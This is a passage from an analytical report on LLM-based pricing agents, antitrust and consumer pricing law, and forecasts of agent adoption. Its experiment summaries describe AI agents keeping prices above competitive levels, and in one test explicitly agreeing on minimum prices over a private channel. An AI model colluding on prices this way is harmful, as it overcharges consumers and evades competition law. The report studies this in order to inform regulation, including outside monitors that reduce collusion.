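The final law could still change sellers' behaviour because it makes suing easier. A plaintiff under California's antitrust law now only has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, and doesn't have to rule out that the companies acted independently. More cases may survive a motion to dismiss, after which they become much more expensive to defend. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether federal courts will apply the easier standard. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* explains that a companion law, SB 763, added civil penalties and raised the maximum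 criminal penalties.

The consumer laws discourage sellers from using personal data to set prices, but hardly discourage them from using agents. New York's label must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", which few shops would want beside a product. A shop can leave the label off by charging everyone the same price, even if an agent chose that price. Connecticut's law also exempts price changes justified by supply and demand, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Midyear Personalized Pricing Roundup* (2026).

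Penalties under Maryland's act are up to $10,000 for a violation and $25,000 for a repeat (DLA Piper, 2026). But the state must give a retailer 45 days to correct a violation before taking action, and a retailer that corrects it in time pays nothing. Shoppers can't sue under the act. Consumer Reports' *Statement on the signing of Maryland's Protection from Predatory Pricing Act* says it has "too many industry-friendly loopholes". New Jersey's law is a stronger deterrent because shoppers can sue for triple damages.

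Laws that restrict personalised pricing could help sellers collude, since rivals notice price cuts more easily when every customer sees the same price. This effect is speculative, and it isn't a good reason to allow personalised pricing that harms shoppers.

### Bills that could change the rules

Several proposals would go further:

- New York's One Fair Price Act would replace the label with a general ban on surveillance pricing. The legislature passed it in June 2026 but had not sent it to the governor by 2 September, the latest date for which Greenberg Traurig gives its status.
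- A separate New York bill would ban both surveillance pricing and electronic shelf labels in larger grocery shops and pharmacies. *New York grocery pricing bill faces renewed push after stalling in Assembly* (2026) reports that it passed the Senate by 50 votes to 10, and that its sponsor plans to reintroduce it in 2027.
- California's AB 2564, a surveillance pricing bill for retailers, passed both houses but missed the deadline for a final vote on 31 August, according to Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*. Supporters will have to start again.
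- Two Michigan bills had passed the state's House by August, while Pennsylvania legislators were considering several competing ones.

New York City moved faster than the state. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that the city council approved its own ban in November 2026.

A rule that keeps shops on paper price tags would slow pricing agents more than most rules on personal data would. New Jersey will block new electronic labels for a year from February 2027, which will delay faster pricing in some shops but not cap it. Shops that already have electronic labels can keep using them.

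Federal rules are less certain. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on personalised pricing. The agency said it had no power to ban the practice in all circumstances, but that businesses could break the law by failing to tell consumers how they use personal data to set prices.

### Guidance and enforcement in Britain and Europe

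The CMA's March 2026 guidance explains how existing UK law applies to pricing software. Businesses may not share competitively sensitive information with rivals, directly or through a vendor, and should be careful when using the same algorithm as a competitor. A vendor can also be liable if it advises competing businesses using confidential information from each of them. For tools based on language models, the CMA suggests testing different instructions and adding explicit limits against collusion.

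The guidance isn't binding in itself, but a company that breaks competition law can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover, and individuals can be disqualified as directors or convicted of a crime. The CMA offers up to £250,000 to people who report illegal cartels. It also reduces penalties for firms that confess, and has extended this leniency to firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Rewards and leniency work best when several people know about the conduct. A vendor's employees and clients might report a shared scheme, whereas separate agents could keep prices high without anyone realising there is something to report.

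Two days before publishing its guidance, the CMA began investigating three hotel chains suspected of exchanging sensitive information through a data analytics provider. *Pricing tools in the crosshairs* (Eichlin, Plötz and colleagues, 2026) also describes a Spanish investigation of the ride-hailing companies Uber, Cabify and Bolt. According to Paul, Weiss, the European Commission is conducting several confidential investigations into algorithmic pricing, and Dutch and Italian authorities are examining airlines. EU competition law prohibits anticompetitive coordination and the abuse of a dominant position in every industry, whether or not software is involved.

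Germany's competition authority prohibited Amazon from using automated price controls to influence what independent sellers charge, and took €59 million from the company. A marketplace that turned on a built-in pricing agent for its sellers would have to consider whether it was controlling their prices.

### How rules on shared software could favour separate agents

Suppose a car rental company can earn an extra $200,000 a year with a vendor's shared pricing software or $180,000 with its own agent. The shared software carries an extra 2% chance each year of a lawsuit that would cost $2 million to defend, an expected cost of $40,000 a year. The company therefore does better by $20,000 a year with its own agent, even if it would win the lawsuit.

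American law creates this kind of incentive. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that AB 325 doesn't affect a business that uses its own proprietary pricing tool. Paul, Weiss similarly advise clients that the legal risk is lower when a vendor keeps each client's data separate, and higher when clients delegate pricing authority to the vendor. The RealPage settlement and state bans on rental pricing software also target the use of competitors' private data.

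Separate agents may still learn to avoid competing. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, simulated two firms that each used Google's Gemini to decide how much of two products to make. The agents saw the same market data but not each other's profits or strategies. When their instructions stressed efficiency, they split the market after two rounds, each dominating one product, but when aggressive instructions told them to outperform the competitor, they had only partly specialised after five. Jain and Kiran see a danger in harmless-sounding instructions, which rules on code and data may overlook. The experiment ran for only ten rounds in each setup, and specialisation can be efficient. It therefore shows that coordination is possible, but not how likely it is in a real market.

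Proving an agreement would be much harder in such a case. When sellers share software, plaintiffs can look for pooled data, contracts and messages from the vendor, but with separate agents they may find only similar prices, which also occur when firms compete. AB 325 makes it easier to start a lawsuit but still requires a conspiracy or coercion. A court could examine the reasoning that language model agents write down, but a passage about avoiding a price war wouldn't show that two companies had agreed to anything. The CMA's market investigations partly address this problem, since they don't require proof of an agreement.

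The boundary isn't completely clear, because rivals' separate agents might run on the same language model and read one another's public prices. A plaintiff could then argue that the model is a common pricing algorithm, though a common algorithm alone wouldn't prove a conspiracy.

No one has yet reliably measured how many firms have switched from shared software to their own agents because of the law. Small firms probably won't build their own and will keep using vendors that stop pooling data. Cheap language models make a separate agent more affordable, so more firms could switch. A decline in shared-data software doesn't necessarily mean that sellers are delegating less, because some may have moved from level 1 recommendations to level 3 agents.

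### The cases for restraint and for strict rules

Gardner and Londoño argue for restraint in *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?* (2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They argue that finding the right price is expensive, and that software lets firms do it faster and with less waste. Suppose a supermarket has 20 salads that expire tonight. At $6 each, it sells ten for $60 and throws ten away. If software cuts the price to $4 in the afternoon and the shop sells 18 over the evening, it earns $72 and throws away two, and shoppers pay less.

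They also argue that vendors help small firms compete with large ones that can afford their own pricing teams. This is plausible, and a ban on all shared software would hurt small firms most. Simulations in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) give some further support. When many sellers use algorithms to choose both prices and advertising bids, average prices can be lower, partly because algorithms that keep bids low reduce sellers' costs.

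Gardner and Londoño are less convincing when they say existing antitrust law is enough. That law can deal with vendors that pool private data, but it does not clearly cover separate agents that keep prices high without an agreement. They prefer to address this by making it easier for new competitors to enter a market. That would help, but a town's third fuel station or a new airline takes years to arrive, while software can change prices in minutes.

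Supporters of strict rules argue that buyers can't protect themselves from practices they can't see. States Newsroom's *States begin banning ‘surveillance pricing’ that uses personal data to charge more* (2026) reports advocates arguing that shoppers generally don't know what others pay. Retail and technology groups reply that broad bans could end useful discounts and be expensive to follow. The advocates' argument is strong for personalised prices, and a similar one applies to collusion, since a shopper can't tell whether a high price reflects high costs or sellers' software no longer undercutting rivals. But this reasoning supports disclosure and testing more than a ban on pricing agents, many of which may lower prices.

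Jain and Kiran propose that firms disclose the instructions they give to pricing agents and test the agents in simulated markets before using them. Testing could catch some collusive behaviour without evidence of an agreement, but it would add to the fixed cost of delegation. If tests cost the online shop in the earlier example $5,000 a year, its break-even sales would rise from $2.5 million to $3.75 million. A testing requirement would therefore concentrate the use of pricing agents among large sellers.

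## How much adoption it takes for prices to rise

Delegating pricing to software doesn't by itself raise prices. In Germany's two-station fuel markets, margins rose only where both stations had adopted it. Researchers don't yet have such field evidence for language model agents, so they study them in simulated markets, where they can vary how many sellers use an agent, which model it runs on and what information it gets about rivals.

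### Two agents with the same goal

Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each run lasted 300 rounds. Each agent received its own notes and recent results, its rival's prices (but not sales), and a limit on what any customer would pay. The agents weren't told that their rivals were software, and they couldn't exchange messages.

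The researchers compared two sets of instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore many strategies. The cautious set added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The aggressive set allowed risky experiments and stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Each version had 21 runs, and the researchers measured prices over the last 50 rounds. With the aggressive instructions, the average price was 1.69, about 15% above the competitive level, and the profit gain was 55%. With the cautious instructions, prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Telling agents with the aggressive instructions to prefer earlier profit to later profit made almost no difference.

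When one seller used the cautious agent and the other used the aggressive one, both charged more than the competitive price, but the aggressive agent charged less than its rival and earned more. A seller whose rival uses a cautious agent may therefore gain by making its own agent's instructions more aggressive. If every seller did so, prices would fall towards 1.69, which is still well above the competitive level.

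The agents' notes sometimes mentioned avoiding price wars. To find out whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers went back to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence such as "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices to protect profit margins", erased its other notes and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were on average 0.039 higher than the originals, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences in favor of undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The reasoning influences the price, but one sentence in one round explains only a small part of the increase.

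The agents retaliated only mildly. When a rival's price was ten cents lower, an agent with the cautious instructions priced about one cent lower in the next round, and one with the aggressive instructions about a fifth of a cent lower. Responses that small would hardly deter a rival from undercutting, so the high prices may depend more on the agents' caution than on punishment. But these are averages over ordinary price movements, and an agent might respond more strongly to a sudden large cut.

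In February 2026 the researchers repeated the cautious version with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. The average price was 1.79, 22% above the competitive level, and the profit gain was 43%. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, the profit gain would have been about 89%, so prices must have varied a lot between runs or between sellers. GPT-5.2 still overcharged customers but was less successful than the earlier model at turning high prices into profit.

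### Different agents and more sellers

Keppo and colleagues used the same kind of market to test what happens when the agents differ. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model. A patient agent was told to value future profit almost as much as present profit, while a short-sighted one considered only the current round. They ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

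The researchers measured every price increase from 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. If demand otherwise stays the same, that price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. The last column of the table uses these lower prices.

| Sellers | Average price | Increase as reported | Increase over the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
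| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning algorithm | 1.58 | 8% | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

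Two short-sighted agents charged the competitive price because they gave no weight to later retaliation. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one didn't help buyers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead, although the pair took more than twice as long to settle.

The results for larger markets are less reassuring in the corrected column. Three agents reached the monopoly price, which is also 2.00 with three sellers. Four agents overcharged by about as much as two did. Five agents did not settle within 1,000 rounds, and their figure is based on the lowest price in the final round, so it is the least certain of the three. Adding sellers seems to make coordination slower and less stable, but these results don't support a rule that four or five sellers are enough to keep prices competitive.

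### Markets that mix model families

Real rivals may buy agents built on different companies' models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this in markets with four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers used the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The table leaves out the three combinations that paired GPT with one other model.

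| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 of 20 |
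| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The figure for GPT is negative because its prices were too high, not because of competition. They drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, which hurt both buyers and sellers.

Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were in the market mattered more. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and then mostly held them steady, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. The clearest exception was the market with one of each model, where half of the 20 runs ended near the competitive price and three ended near the monopoly outcome.

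In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept prices high, but DeepSeek charged six cents less on average and earned more profit. After the opening rounds, Gemini cut its own price in response to only 22% of new undercuts. Even so, the Gemini sellers would probably be worse off if they both switched to DeepSeek, because Gemini's profit gain in the mixed market was 59%, while the average gain in markets with four DeepSeek sellers was 24%. A model that keeps prices high could therefore be worth using even if it earns less than its competitors.

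Lee tested only one set of instructions, and models change every few months, so the ranking of models won't last. None of the differences between the two-model markets and their single-model equivalents is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) also found collusion in a set of markets that included pairs of models from different companies. The sellers chose quantities instead of prices. Half of the 90 runs without any rules ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the agents' instructions had no reliable effect, but an outside system that detected coordination and imposed penalties reduced severe collusion to 5.6% of runs.

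Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without it, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but doesn't report the prices or the number of runs. Identical prices can also result from fierce competition, so the test is much stronger evidence that agents will fix prices when they can talk privately than that they overcharge when they can't.

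The same post warns that agents built on one model tend to act alike, which can also break up cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the others, but all do better if nobody does. When the agents played this game, they all chose betrayal at the same moment and lowered their own rewards.

### A single seller who prices by hand

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) uses a mathematical proof to show what happens if one seller replaces its pricing agent with a person. In the paper's market, N sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to produce. Prices run from 0 to 1, and the cheapest seller gets every customer. The agents' strategies form an equilibrium, so no seller can do better by changing its own strategy. The person follows a "no-regret" strategy, which earns about as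 much over time as the best fixed price would have.

If the seller who switches was earning no more than the median profit, the average market price afterwards can't exceed

(ln N + 1) ÷ N

The argument has three steps:

1. The agents were in equilibrium, so the switch can't have made this seller richer. Its profit is still a small slice of what the market could yield.
2. A no-regret seller always captures a certain minimum share of the market's total revenue, however the others respond.
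3. If a guaranteed share of the revenue is small, the total must be small too, and therefore so is the price.

The limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.60 with four, 0.33 with ten and 0.20 with 20. These are maximums, and the real price could be much lower. For example, if the agents charge 1 until someone undercuts them and 0 from then on, a person who tries 0.99 ends the high price completely. But the limit guarantees little in small markets, where collusion is most likely. It also fails if the agents can tell which seller has switched and adapt to it, in which case prices can stay high in a market of any size.

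The assumption that one seller can serve every customer matters a great deal. A family-run hotel with 12 rooms can undercut a city's big chains all year without taking many of their guests. A human seller may also prefer to follow the high price rather than undercut it. Collina and colleagues cite laboratory experiments with mixed results. In two, prices rose as more sellers used algorithms, but in another, markets that mixed people and algorithms sometimes had lower prices than markets with people alone.

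### Experiments that ended in competition

Bichler and colleagues found that the design of an agent can matter as much as the model behind it. They tested sellers of identical goods, for which the competitive price is close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. A cheaper design gave agents only a summary of past results and had them choose the probability of charging each price every 25 rounds. When these agents faced each other, their prices moved towards the competitive level. Sellers might choose this design just to save money.

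When designs were combined, an agent of the first kind could hold a high price while another learned to charge just below it, which kept both prices above cost. Conventional learning algorithms were more competitive. Of their 28 pairings, 25 ended with prices near cost, although some took hundreds of thousands of rounds to get there.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the cautious instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% of runs ended above the monopoly price. With the aggressive instructions, the average price was below the competitive price. GPT-4 had overcharged under both sets of instructions, so a result from one model is a poor guide to how another will set prices.

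Garra also tried adding a warning to the instructions, which reduced overcharging but didn't eliminate it. Making the agents expect to pay damages in proportion to the harm they caused worked better. With the cautious instructions, it brought prices close to the competitive level.

### From simulated markets to real ones

Fish and colleagues caution that their simple market leaves out many complexities of real ones. Some of these would make collusion harder, but others could make it easier.

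New competitors are the best-tested case. When Garra added a seller that priced at random, prices fell below the competitive benchmark for that market, a stronger effect than the warning or the damages had. Random pricing is an extreme assumption, though, because a real entrant would try to make money and might subscribe to the same pricing agent as the other sellers.

In most of these experiments, the agents did not know what demand was, but it hardly changed. When Fish and colleagues made demand random, a change in conditions moved total sales by less than 3% at a price of 1.70, whereas a shop's umbrella sales can triple on a wet day. Larger swings in demand make it harder for an agent to learn which price is most profitable, and could lead to accidental price cuts that rivals mistake for attacks. Such swings would be less likely to hide deliberate undercutting in markets where anyone can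 look up a rival's price.

The pricing experiments also gave each seller only one product. An agent that prices 10,000 products can't affordably study a hundred rounds of history for each, so its owner might choose a cheaper design of the kind that priced competitively. But two supermarkets that compete on thousands of products have more ways to retaliate. One could respond to the other's cheaper brand of nappies by cutting the price of coffee. They could also avoid competing by specialising, as the agents did in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' multi-product markets.

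In the laboratory experiment on delegation, participants who kept overriding their algorithm helped keep its collusive effect small. Human supervision in a real company may help buyers less, and could end competition more often than collusion. A manager who sees profits collapse in a price war will probably raise the agent's minimum price, while one who sees unusually high profits has little reason to look for a problem.

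These gaps make it risky to use the simulated increases of 7–46% as forecasts. In the German fuel study, pump prices rose about 3% where both stations had adopted, and prices across a tenth of consumer spending could rise by that much without most shoppers noticing. The simulations are more useful for identifying which conditions matter, such as whether agents see each other's prices and how many sellers use them.

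### What buying agents could change

No experiment described here combines pricing agents with buying agents that switch sellers faster than people do, but the two-seller market gives an idea of the effect. Its demand formula uses 0.25 for how different the products seem to buyers. Buying agents that compare every offer and care less about brands would lower that number, so the table compares 0.25 with 0.10.

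| | Ordinary shoppers (0.25) | Buying agents (0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.20 |
| Monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Each seller's profit if both charge 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.342 |
| Extra profit from the best one-round undercut | 0.017 | 0.104 |
| Profit lost in one round at the competitive price | 0.081 | 0.242 |

Buying agents make undercutting about six times as profitable, which makes collusion more fragile. The punishment also becomes harsher, and a single round of it still costs the undercutter more than twice what it gained, so patient sellers could keep charging 1.70. Collusion would then harm buyers more, since they would pay 42% more than the competitive price instead of 15%. The gap widens because faster switching lowers the competitive price much more than the monopoly price.

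Buying agents would help most if they moved many orders before rivals could match a price cut, or if sellers could offer them discounts that rivals can't see. Keppo and colleagues give some reason to expect private discounts to work, since they found that the price increase fell from 22% to 7% when one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices.

Buying agents with poor judgement could instead weaken price competition, even if sellers' agents never learned to collude. The bias towards the first reply in Microsoft's simulated marketplace would have this effect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers each learn, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, which harms consumers.

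### The arithmetic of all rivals adopting

Suppose prices rise only when every seller in a market uses a pricing agent, as the German duopolies suggest. If each seller adopts independently with probability p, the share of markets with n sellers that are fully automated is

pⁿ

| Sellers with an agent | Two-seller markets fully automated | Three-seller markets | Four-seller markets |
|---|---|---|---|
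| 30% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| 84% | 71% | 59% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |

When half of all sellers use an agent, a quarter of two-seller markets are fully automated, but only 6% of four-seller markets are. Adoption has to reach 84% for half of the four-seller markets to be fully automated. Harm would therefore lag well behind adoption at first and then catch up quickly. As adoption rises from 50% to 90%, the share of four-seller markets that are fully automated grows more than tenfold.

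Requiring every seller to adopt an agent may be too strict, because a small seller that can't serve many customers won't force the others to cut their prices. If three agents out of four are enough, 31% of four-seller markets qualify at 50% adoption. Half qualify at about 61% adoption, which is more than 20 percentage points lower than if all four sellers must adopt. The experiments don't show which rule is right.

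Adoption also tends to cluster within markets. In the German two-station markets, about 23% of stations had adopted the software. If stations had decided independently, both would have adopted in about 5% of these markets, but both had adopted in about 8%. This may be because neighbours face similar conditions or hear from the same sales representative.

A shared vendor or marketplace can have a much larger effect. Suppose that in a share v of markets, one company supplies all the sellers and turns on a pricing agent for either all of them or none. The fully automated share is then

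v × p + (1 − v) × pⁿ

When v is 30% and overall adoption is 50%, 19% of four-seller markets are fully automated instead of 6%, and the share reaches half when adoption is about 78%. If every market had a single supplier, the share at 50% adoption would be 50%. So at 50% national adoption, anywhere from 6% to 50% of four-seller markets could be fully automated, and a few software updates could be enough to reach the upper end.

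Sharing a model makes the agents in fully automated markets more alike but, unlike sharing a vendor, doesn't make more markets fully automated. If sellers chose at random among four equally popular models, about 9% of fully automated four-seller markets would have one of each, the combination that came closest to competition in the markets Lee tested. Only 2% would have a single model, and the rest would have partial mixes, some of which were among the most collusive in Lee's tests. If one model had 70% of sellers and the other three had 10% each, 24% of these markets would have a single model and only 2% would have one of each.

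## Projecting adoption

If prices rise mainly where most rivals use pricing agents, the timing of any harm depends on how quickly adoption grows from today's low levels. A projection can start from the AI share of pricing jobs for sellers and the share of orders placed by agents for buyers. Both shares are so small that the projection depends more on the choice of growth curve than on the data.

### Exponential and logistic growth

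A share grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor every year:

share after t years = starting share × 2^(d × t)

Here d is the number of doublings per year. Rearranging the formula gives the wait for any target:

years to target = log₂(target ÷ starting share) ÷ d

No share can grow like this forever, because it can't exceed 100% and often stops well short of that. Logistic growth, also called an S-curve, starts out almost exponential and then levels off at a ceiling:

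share in year t = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))

The number k sets the speed of adoption, and m is the year the share reaches half its ceiling. The odds (the share divided by its remaining distance to the ceiling) grow by the same factor every year, so a forecaster who assumes a ceiling needs only two measurements to draw the curve.

Early measurements can't fix the ceiling itself. While the share is small, the 1 in the formula hardly matters, which leaves

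share ≈ (ceiling × e^(−k × m)) × e^(k × t)

Early adoption data determine only a combination of the S-curve's ceiling and midpoint, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint fits as well as a low ceiling with an early one. Even at a tenth of its ceiling, an S-curve is only 10% below the exponential curve it started on, and errors in adoption data are often larger than that.

### An S-curve through the job postings

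The AI share of US pricing jobs rose from 0.12% in 2010 to 3% in 2025, according to Avaradi and colleagues. That is about 24% growth a year. If it continued exponentially, the share would reach 50% in 2038 and an impossible 100% in 2041. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100% gets to 50% more slowly:

1. The odds were 0.12 ÷ 99.88 = 0.0012 in 2010 and 3 ÷ 97 = 0.0309 in 2025.
2. The speed is k = ln(0.0309 ÷ 0.0012) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.217 per year.
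3. At a 50% share the odds are 1, which takes another ln(1 ÷ 0.0309) ÷ 0.217 ≈ 16 years, until 2041.

The 100% ceiling is an assumption. Each curve in the table passes exactly through both measurements.

| Assumed ceiling | 2030 | 2035 | 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% | 8.2% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 7.5% | 15% | 24% |
| 100% | 8.4% | 21% | 50% |

The curves are less than three percentage points apart in 2030, so several more years of data might not show which ceiling is right.

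The projection also depends on the final year chosen. With a 100% ceiling, a curve from 2010 to the 2021 peak of 1.61% reaches 50% in 2038, while one that ends at the early 2024 figure of 1.34% reaches it in about 2049. Since part of the jump to 3% may come from a change in definition, 2041 could easily be several years too early for this series.

The estimate of 50% adoption around 2041 could be too late, because job postings miss firms that buy their pricing software. If adoption had always been five times the share in the postings, the same calculation would give a date around 2033. The factor of five is invented, but adoption is likely to be higher than the postings show. The gap could widen, because firms will need fewer specialists as AI tools make pricing agents easier to install.

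Avaradi and colleagues also found that AI pricing jobs stayed a stable share of all AI jobs. The growth in pricing jobs therefore mostly followed the boom in AI hiring overall, and projecting it forward largely means assuming that the boom will continue.

### When agents might place 5% of online orders

Orders placed by agents over the 2026 Black Friday weekend made up about 0.05% of Stripe's payments by value. A rise to 5% would be a hundredfold increase, or log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings. The table shows how long that would take at different growth rates, counting from the end of November 2026.

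| Growth rate | Doublings per year | Years to 5% | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| eMarketer's forecast for AI-driven sales, 2026–2030 | 0.58 | 11.5 | 2038 |
| One doubling a year | 1 | 6.6 | 2033 |
| Shopify's agent sales, 2025–2026 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2030 |
| Two doublings a year | 2 | 3.3 | 2030 |
| Forter's agent orders, peak season 2025 to 2026 | 7.6 | 0.9 | 2027 |
| Forter's agent orders, September to November 2026 | 17 | 0.4 | 2027 |

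The 0.05% share is agent orders from 2026 divided by Stripe's total payments over the same weekend in 2025. If total payments grew by 30% in between, the true share was just under 0.04%, and the target is 0.4 doublings further away. At one doubling a year, that adds about five months to the projection.

The growth rate is a much bigger source of uncertainty. If agent orders kept growing as fast as they did in autumn 2026, agents would place every online order by the following summer, which is absurd. That growth started from almost nothing and coincided with a major product launch and the run-up to the holidays. In the week Forter first detected Meta's Muse, agent orders were already up 229% on a month earlier. One launch can multiply a tiny number of orders, but the next hundredfold rise requires many ordinary shoppers to change their habits. It may also depend on whether Meta is willing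 to keep Muse free. Landymore reports that Meta hopes to cover Muse's running costs with fees on agents' purchases.

In *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*, Ehsan (2026) reports a slower rise at Shopify, whose software runs many online shops. The comparison is from one Black Friday to the next, which removes the seasonal effect. But Ehsan notes that nobody has given a dollar figure for these sales, so they could again have started from a tiny base.

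A low ceiling on agents' share of orders would also delay the date they reach 5%. If their share starts out doubling every year but never exceeds 10%, reaching 5% takes 7.6 years instead of 6.6. With a ceiling of 6% it takes 9.2 years, and with a ceiling of 4% agents never reach 5%.

### How fast comparable technologies spread

Forecasters often check a projection against a reference class, a set of similar cases with known outcomes. The last column of the table compares adoption speeds by how long the odds of adoption took to double, assuming a 100% ceiling for every case.

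| Technology | Period | Change in share | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, share of US retail sales | Late 1999 to late 2011 | 0.6% to 5.1% | 3.8 years |
| | Late 2011 to mid-2026 | 5.1% to 17.1% | 7.5 years |
| Automated buying, share of US display advertising | 2013 to 2016 | 24% to 73% | 1 year |
| | 2016 to about 2018 | 73% to 82.5% | 2.5 years |
| Rental pricing software, share of flats studied | 2006 to 2011 | 2% to 25% | 1.2 years |
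| | 2011 to 2019 | 25% to 34% | 13 years |

All three slowed down, which suggests that their real ceilings were below 100% or that the last adopters were much harder to persuade.

Online shopping is the best comparison for buying agents, because it also required millions of households to trust a new way of paying. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*, the online share took two years to double from 0.6% to 1.2%. The next three doublings took 3.5, 6 and 7 years. Someone who fitted an S-curve with a 100% ceiling to the first two years would have predicted that half of all retail sales would be online by mid-2014. The actual share was about 6.4%.

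The series also shows that a sudden jump can be misleading. Online shopping went from 11.9% to 16.3% of retail sales in a single quarter at the start of the pandemic, fell back to 14.2% by 2022, and didn't reach 16.3% again until 2025. The latest U.S. Census Bureau figure is 17.1%, so agents that placed 5% of online orders would account for less than 1% of US retail sales.

Automated ad buying spread much faster. The research firm eMarketer put the automated share of US display advertising at 24% in 2013 and 45% in 2014 in its *Digital Display Roundup* (2015). It counted any ad sold through a software connection, including connections that big platforms built for themselves, so rapid growth at Facebook alone could raise the figure. Adoption varied by industry. In 2015, eMarketer expected retailers to spend 70% of their display budgets this way but healthcare companies only 25%. The final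 gains were slow here too. eMarketer's *Programmatic is driving growth in worldwide display ad spending* has the worldwide share passing half in 2014 but reaching 90% only in 2026.

Electronic trading can spread even faster. In 1997 and 1998, nearly all trading in German government bond futures shifted from a trading floor in London to a screen-based exchange in Frankfurt. Traders want to be where other traders are, so each departure gave the rest another reason to leave. Shops don't have the same incentive to follow one another, since a seller can use a pricing agent whether or not its rivals do.

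Marketplace repricing is the closest comparison for sellers, but there is no reliable estimate of its growth rate because Chen and colleagues counted likely repricers on Amazon only in 2014 and 2015. Rental software is therefore a better guide.

These speeds give very different dates for when agents will place 5% of orders. If the odds doubled as fast as they did for automated ads between 2013 and 2016, agents would reach 5% in 2033. The early pace of rental software gives 2035, and the pace of online shopping up to 2011 gives about 2052. The last date is probably too late, because the Census series starts at 0.6% and misses the earliest and fastest growth. Shoppers also already have the phones, cards and delivery services that agents need. One doubling a year is a reasonable central assumption and gives 2033. A range from 2030 to 2038 covers speeds from two doublings a year down to the pace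 in eMarketer's forecast for AI-driven sales. A date after 2033 is more likely than one before it, because growth slowed in all three reference classes.

### What published forecasts count

Most published forecasts of AI shopping run to 2030 and count far more than orders placed by agents. In eMarketer's *US Ecommerce 2026*, Canaves expects AI-driven sales to rise from 3.2% of US online retail in 2026 to 15.8% in 2030. eMarketer's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) gives this growth in dollars, from under $50 billion to nearly $300 billion. These figures cover sales that AI "directly influences", according to eMarketer's *AI Platforms and Assistants Will Directly Influence A Rapidly Growing Share* (2026).

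The forecasts in Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) and Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* (2025) look similar. The Paypers reports a Mastercard forecast that counts people instead of sales.

| Forecaster | What it counts | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
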